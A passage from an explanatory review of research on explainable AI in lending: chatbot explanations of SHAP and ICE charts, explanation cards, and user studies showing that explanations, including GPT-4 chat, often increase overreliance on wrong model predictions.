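| SHAP, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| SHAP, within scope | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
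| SHAP, out of scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE, out of scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

For within-scope questions about ICE curves, the full Navigator group scored 13.4 percentage points higher than the group with only the explanation. Two of the overall SHAP figures, 49.3% and 76.0%, don't quite match the rows below them, which average 44.3% and 71.6% when weighted by the number of questions. The gain from the full Navigator is about 27 points with either pair of figures.

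Most of the improvement was in recognising questions outside the explanation's scope. Scope disclosure helped, and the fourth step added another 16 points for SHAP and 26 for ICE. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing a second explanation makes the limits of the first clearer. The fourth step made no significant difference on within-scope questions, which is to be expected because both chatbots answered those the same way. Even with the full Navigator, people got more than a third of the out-of-scope questions wrong.

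### Other reasons for the gains

The trial had no group with an ordinary chatbot that supplied the right explanation without discussing scope. It therefore shows that the fourth step adds something to the third, but not whether the fourth would work as well alone. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because such a chatbot had not reliably corrected people in the interviews. The interviews are weak evidence for this, since only nine people took part and they used the chatbot after two rounds of forming and defending their own readings.

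People may also have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Anyone who gave that answer every time would have scored 60%, more than either group with only an explanation and almost as much as the SHAP group with scope disclosure. Only the chatbot groups received instructions to find out what the explanation could and could not show, along with suggested questions about its limits.

Scores also rose on the within-scope questions, where "cannot tell" was wrong and choosing it indiscriminately would have lowered them. In the SHAP group with the full Navigator, people chose "cannot tell" for 65.7% of the out-of-scope questions and at most 19.6% of the within-scope ones, so they were clearly distinguishing between the two kinds of question. We don't know how much better they did this than people without a chatbot, because the published results count answers only as right or wrong. Some of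 the gain could still come from a greater willingness to say "cannot tell" when in doubt.

The chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study. The extra time might explain why they did better than the groups with only an explanation, but not why the full Navigator group did better than the scope disclosure group, since those two groups took almost the same amount of time.

The trial also leaves practical questions open. Participants had to ask at least ten questions and asked about 12 on average, so we don't know how many people would use the Navigator by choice. In a check of 100 questions, the software chose the right tool for 83, so about one question in six might get an unsuitable explanation. Participants also took the test straight after the conversation and did not have to act on what they had learned.

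### Corrections that come with the explanation

The Navigator can correct a misreading only if the applicant asks something that reveals it. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which state an explanation's limits from the start. In their example, a bank advises an applicant without savings to put aside 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that the advice also holds for larger savings, but only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job could alter the decision. To write such a card, the bank has to find these limits itself by checking how the model behaves around the applicant's case.

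Günther and colleagues support the cards with proofs and worked examples. Tešić and Hahn's experiment offers some evidence from users, since their fixed note reduced a misreading without any conversation. However, users might not read a longer card, and no one writing a card can anticipate every mistake.

The bank could print corrections for the most common misreadings beside the explanation and leave the rest to a chatbot. It might write under the applicant's SHAP chart, "These bars do not show what would happen if you changed something. With a debt ratio of 35% and no other changes, we would have approved the loan." Like a refutation text, this note corrects the tempting inference and then gives the answer the applicant wanted.

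## Reliance on wrong predictions

A loan officer can read an explanation correctly and still follow a wrong prediction, a mistake called overreliance. For example, an officer who would have approved the refused applicant might refuse after seeing the model's score of 0.42, even though the applicant would have repaid the loan. The opposite mistake, underreliance, is ignoring a correct prediction. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with an AI's recommendation when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. Explanations have rarely led to appropriate reliance in experiments, and in some they have made reliance less appropriate.

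### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Counting how often people agree with a model is a poor measure of reliance, because they may have reached the same answer on their own. Researchers therefore often ask people to decide alone first, then show them the prediction and let them change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for such experiments:

switching to a correct prediction = times a person switched ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the model was right

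keeping a right answer = times a person kept their answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the model was wrong

Suppose the officer judges ten applications and is right about six of them, while the model is right about seven. They disagree about five applications. The model is right about three of those and the officer about two. The officer's final accuracy depends on how they respond to the disagreements:

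| The officer's response | Switches to a correct prediction | Keeps a right answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes their mind | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 60% |
| Always follows the model | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 70% |
| Follows the model in some cases | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 70% |
| Always picks the right side | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 90% |

An officer who follows every prediction is exactly as accurate here as one who sometimes overrides them, so measuring accuracy alone can miss overreliance. A bank would also struggle to calculate these measures from its own lending, because if a prediction leads the officer to reject a good applicant, the bank never learns that the applicant would have repaid.

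### The Delft loan study

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used both measures to compare chat interfaces to a dashboard. In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on 11 features such as income and loan amount. They judged each applicant before and after seeing the model's prediction, which was right for seven of the ten.

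One group of about 61 people saw only the prediction. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, a counterfactual and a what-if tool. A third got the same explanations from a rule-based chat with buttons and prewritten messages. A fourth used an evaluative version of this chat, which steered people towards the three features they had named as most important to their first decision. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4 chat, which chose the explanation methods and put the results into words.

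| | No explanation | Dashboard | Rule-based chat | Evaluative chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Switched to a correct prediction | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Final decision agreed with the model | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Average minutes spent on the study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

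All four groups with explanations kept their right answers significantly less often than the group without explanations. The GPT-4 group also kept them significantly less often than the dashboard group, but the other two chat groups did not. The study is good evidence that explanations increased overreliance, and some evidence that the GPT-4 chat increased it further. It does not show that chat in general is worse than a dashboard.

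The evidence that explanations helped people correct their own mistakes is weaker. All four groups with explanations switched to correct predictions more often than the group without them, but the difference was significant only for the rule-based chat. The overall test for this measure gave p = 0.026, above the threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues set because they tested four hypotheses.

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and no group reached the 70% that people would have achieved by copying every prediction. The model was wrong about only three applicants, so each person's score for keeping right answers depends on at most three decisions. The figures might have been quite different with other applicants.

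In the hypothesis test, self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard group and the groups with the rule-based and evaluative chats, although the abstract reports that chat gave people a better understanding of the system than the dashboard did. The abstract also reports higher trust with chat, but the difference from the dashboard was not significant either.

The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations on objective feature understanding, which compares the three features people said mattered most to their decision with SHAP's ranking of what mattered to the model. A low score doesn't necessarily show misunderstanding, since an officer might know that the model relied mainly on credit history and still prefer to go by income. But people in the GPT-4 group ended up agreeing with 89% of the predictions, so most of them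 were not resisting the model and seem to have accepted its predictions without adopting the reasons behind them.

He and colleagues did not preregister the GPT-4 group. They added it as a follow-up to the other four groups, so its members may have differed from the rest in ways that random assignment would have evened out. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer model might describe the explanations more accurately, or it might be more convincing without being more accurate.

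No later trial has settled this question. The closest is the pilot by Kruschel and colleagues, in which a chat did no better than written answers, but it reported no measures of reliance. *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance* (Lomo and Singh, 2025) describes a planned experiment in which people try to detect deception using either static charts or dialogue. Lomo and Singh expect dialogue to help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, the opposite of what happened with GPT-4 in Delft, but they have not yet reported results.

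### The effect of explanations across many studies

The flat accuracy in the Delft study is typical. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis. People who received predictions with explanations outperformed people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with this help would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 64% of the time.

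Most of that benefit came from the predictions. People who saw both predictions and explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw predictions alone, which lowers the 64% to about 53%. In the Delft study, where the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 11 percentage points, an effect of this size would be about one percentage point.

Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in low-risk studies. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases did not differ significantly in how much they helped.

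Haag's analysis covers only the accuracy of decisions with two possible answers. An average effect near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations led them to follow more right predictions and more wrong ones, as the Delft figures suggest.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer meta-analysis that software updates as new studies appear, found that AI assistance improved human performance more in studies where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). The explanations may not have caused this difference, because those studies may also have differed from the others in their tasks or in how good the AI was. On average, people working with AI still did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

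### Is an illusion of understanding the cause?

He and colleagues suggest that explanations increased overreliance through the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one understands how something works better than one does. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts the original research by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people felt they knew how everyday things such as zippers and bicycles worked but became much less confident once they had to explain them in detail.

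In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read explanations that add up each feature's contribution, as SHAP does. They report that participants' sense of understanding fell when it was tested. The loan applicant might likewise feel that three SHAP bars explain their refusal until someone asks what the model would do with a debt ratio of 40%.

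Other experiments show that explanations can raise people's confidence more than their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, a statistical analysis linked the rise in people's trust to a rise in how well they felt they understood. However, trust and understanding were both measured by ratings, which don't show whether people would have followed a wrong prediction.

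The Delft study did not measure the illusion either. He and colleagues could have done so by asking people to rate their understanding before and after explaining how the model worked. Two of their results also fit the theory poorly. The GPT-4 group relied on wrong predictions most, yet it trusted the system slightly less on every measure than the other groups with explanations did, although these differences were not significant.

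People who rated their understanding of the features more highly were less likely to keep a right answer (a correlation of −0.29), and so were people who scored higher on objective feature understanding (−0.30). The second correlation is another awkward result, because real understanding should protect people if false understanding is what misleads them. It may arise because people score higher on the objective measure when they adopt the model's priorities, including when those priorities lead to a mistake.

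### Other possible causes

Fluent, persuasive wording could have the same effect even when people have no illusion about how the model works. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 320 people, who judged 20 cases each. Some predicted whether a student would pass a course, and the rest predicted whether a person had a high income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

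People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but contrary to the researchers' expectation, more persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further. Accuracy hardly changed, because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The explanations were single texts, so a chatbot that answers each objection might still persuade people in a way these could not.

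What seems to matter more is that the explanation argues for the prediction at all. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. The participants had finished high school but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems themselves. Their task was to say whether each answer was correct:

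| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that it was correct | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. Showing people an argument for the model's answer made them accept more answers, both right and wrong. Adding an argument against it reduced acceptance of wrong answers to 47%, but overall accuracy was no better than with the model's full reasoning. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

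Explanations do not always make overreliance worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, not a significant difference. The explanations did not help people spot the wrong advice either.

Effort may also explain overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that people may accept a model's output without checking it when a task demands more than they can process. Fatigue might explain the Delft results, but haste cannot, since the GPT-4 group took the longest. He and colleagues paid people £4 for what they expected to be half an hour's work, plus five pence for each correct decision. The GPT-4 group took 62 minutes on average, and some may have wanted only to finish towards the end.

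The GPT-4 group also saw different content. People using the two button-based chats opened plots of a feature's general effect about 14 times each, while those in the GPT-4 group did so fewer than four times. The GPT-4 group made more use of SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if questions, which concern the individual applicant. Some of them asked the chatbot whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If the chatbot agreed with the prediction, they may have counted that as a second opinion, even though it was drawing on the same model.

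The simplest explanation of the current evidence is that people find a prediction more acceptable when it comes with reasons, whether or not it is right. An illusion of understanding may add to this effect, but no experiment here has separated the two.

### Making people think first

A common remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the model's. Everyone in the Delft study did this, yet the GPT-4 group still abandoned about nine in ten of the correct answers that the model contradicted, so committing first is not enough to prevent reliance on wrong predictions. It may still help a little, but the study can't show this because it had no comparison group that saw the prediction straight away.

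Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to stop and think before they accept advice. Examples include making them decide for themselves before they see the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by He and colleagues, such measures reduced overreliance. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), however, they also increase underreliance.

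The officer with ten applications shows why that drawback matters. Suppose the officer used to follow every prediction, and a forced pause leads them to keep one of their two right answers but also to reject one of the model's three corrections. Their accuracy stays at 70%, so the pause is worthwhile only if the mistakes it prevents would harm the bank or its applicants more than the ones it causes.

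He and colleagues intended their evaluative chat to work similarly, by making people compare their own reasons with the model's. People kept 26% of their right answers with it and 23% with the ordinary rule-based chat, a difference that was not significant. The chat showed people how their reasons differed from the model's, but not which were right.

Showing the model's confidence would not have solved this problem, because that confidence was high for two of the three wrong predictions. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores brought trust closer to the model's reliability but did not make people's decisions more accurate. Teaching people about a system's limits has reduced overreliance in some experiments, though *Does More Advice Help?* notes that this training works only for certain people.

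### Explanations that are cheaper to check than the task

People may also accept wrong predictions because checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues that tested this idea with mazes. Online workers saw which exit an AI predicted was correct and decided whether to accept the prediction.

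Some workers got turn-by-turn directions, which took as long to follow as solving the maze and did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. Others got the AI's route drawn on the maze, so they could see at a glance if it went through a wall. This reduced overreliance, most of all in the hardest mazes and when the route changed colour at the wall. It made no difference in easy mazes, since people could find the exit without help. Overreliance also fell when workers could earn a larger bonus for correct answers.

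The maze results suggest that it is more useful for designers to ask whether an explanation would let someone catch a mistake than whether to explain a prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers some indirect support. People who used an AI's explanations more in their decisions reported relying on the AI more, whereas people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. These are only correlations, and sceptical people may simply be more inclined to look at evidence.

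A loan decision is harder to check than a maze solution, which is visibly wrong if its path crosses a wall. A SHAP chart can show the officer that a short credit history lowered the applicant's score by 0.20, but not whether the applicant will repay. The officer can still check the facts behind the score. Next to the bar for credit history, the software could list the lenders whose records it used and the dates they cover. An officer who saw a three-year gap could then ask the applicant about it, which is much quicker than assessing the whole application again.

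This would catch a wrong prediction only if a wrong or missing fact caused it. If the records were complete and the prediction was still wrong, the officer would have to rely on their own knowledge of lending to notice the error, and the explanation might still persuade them to accept the prediction.
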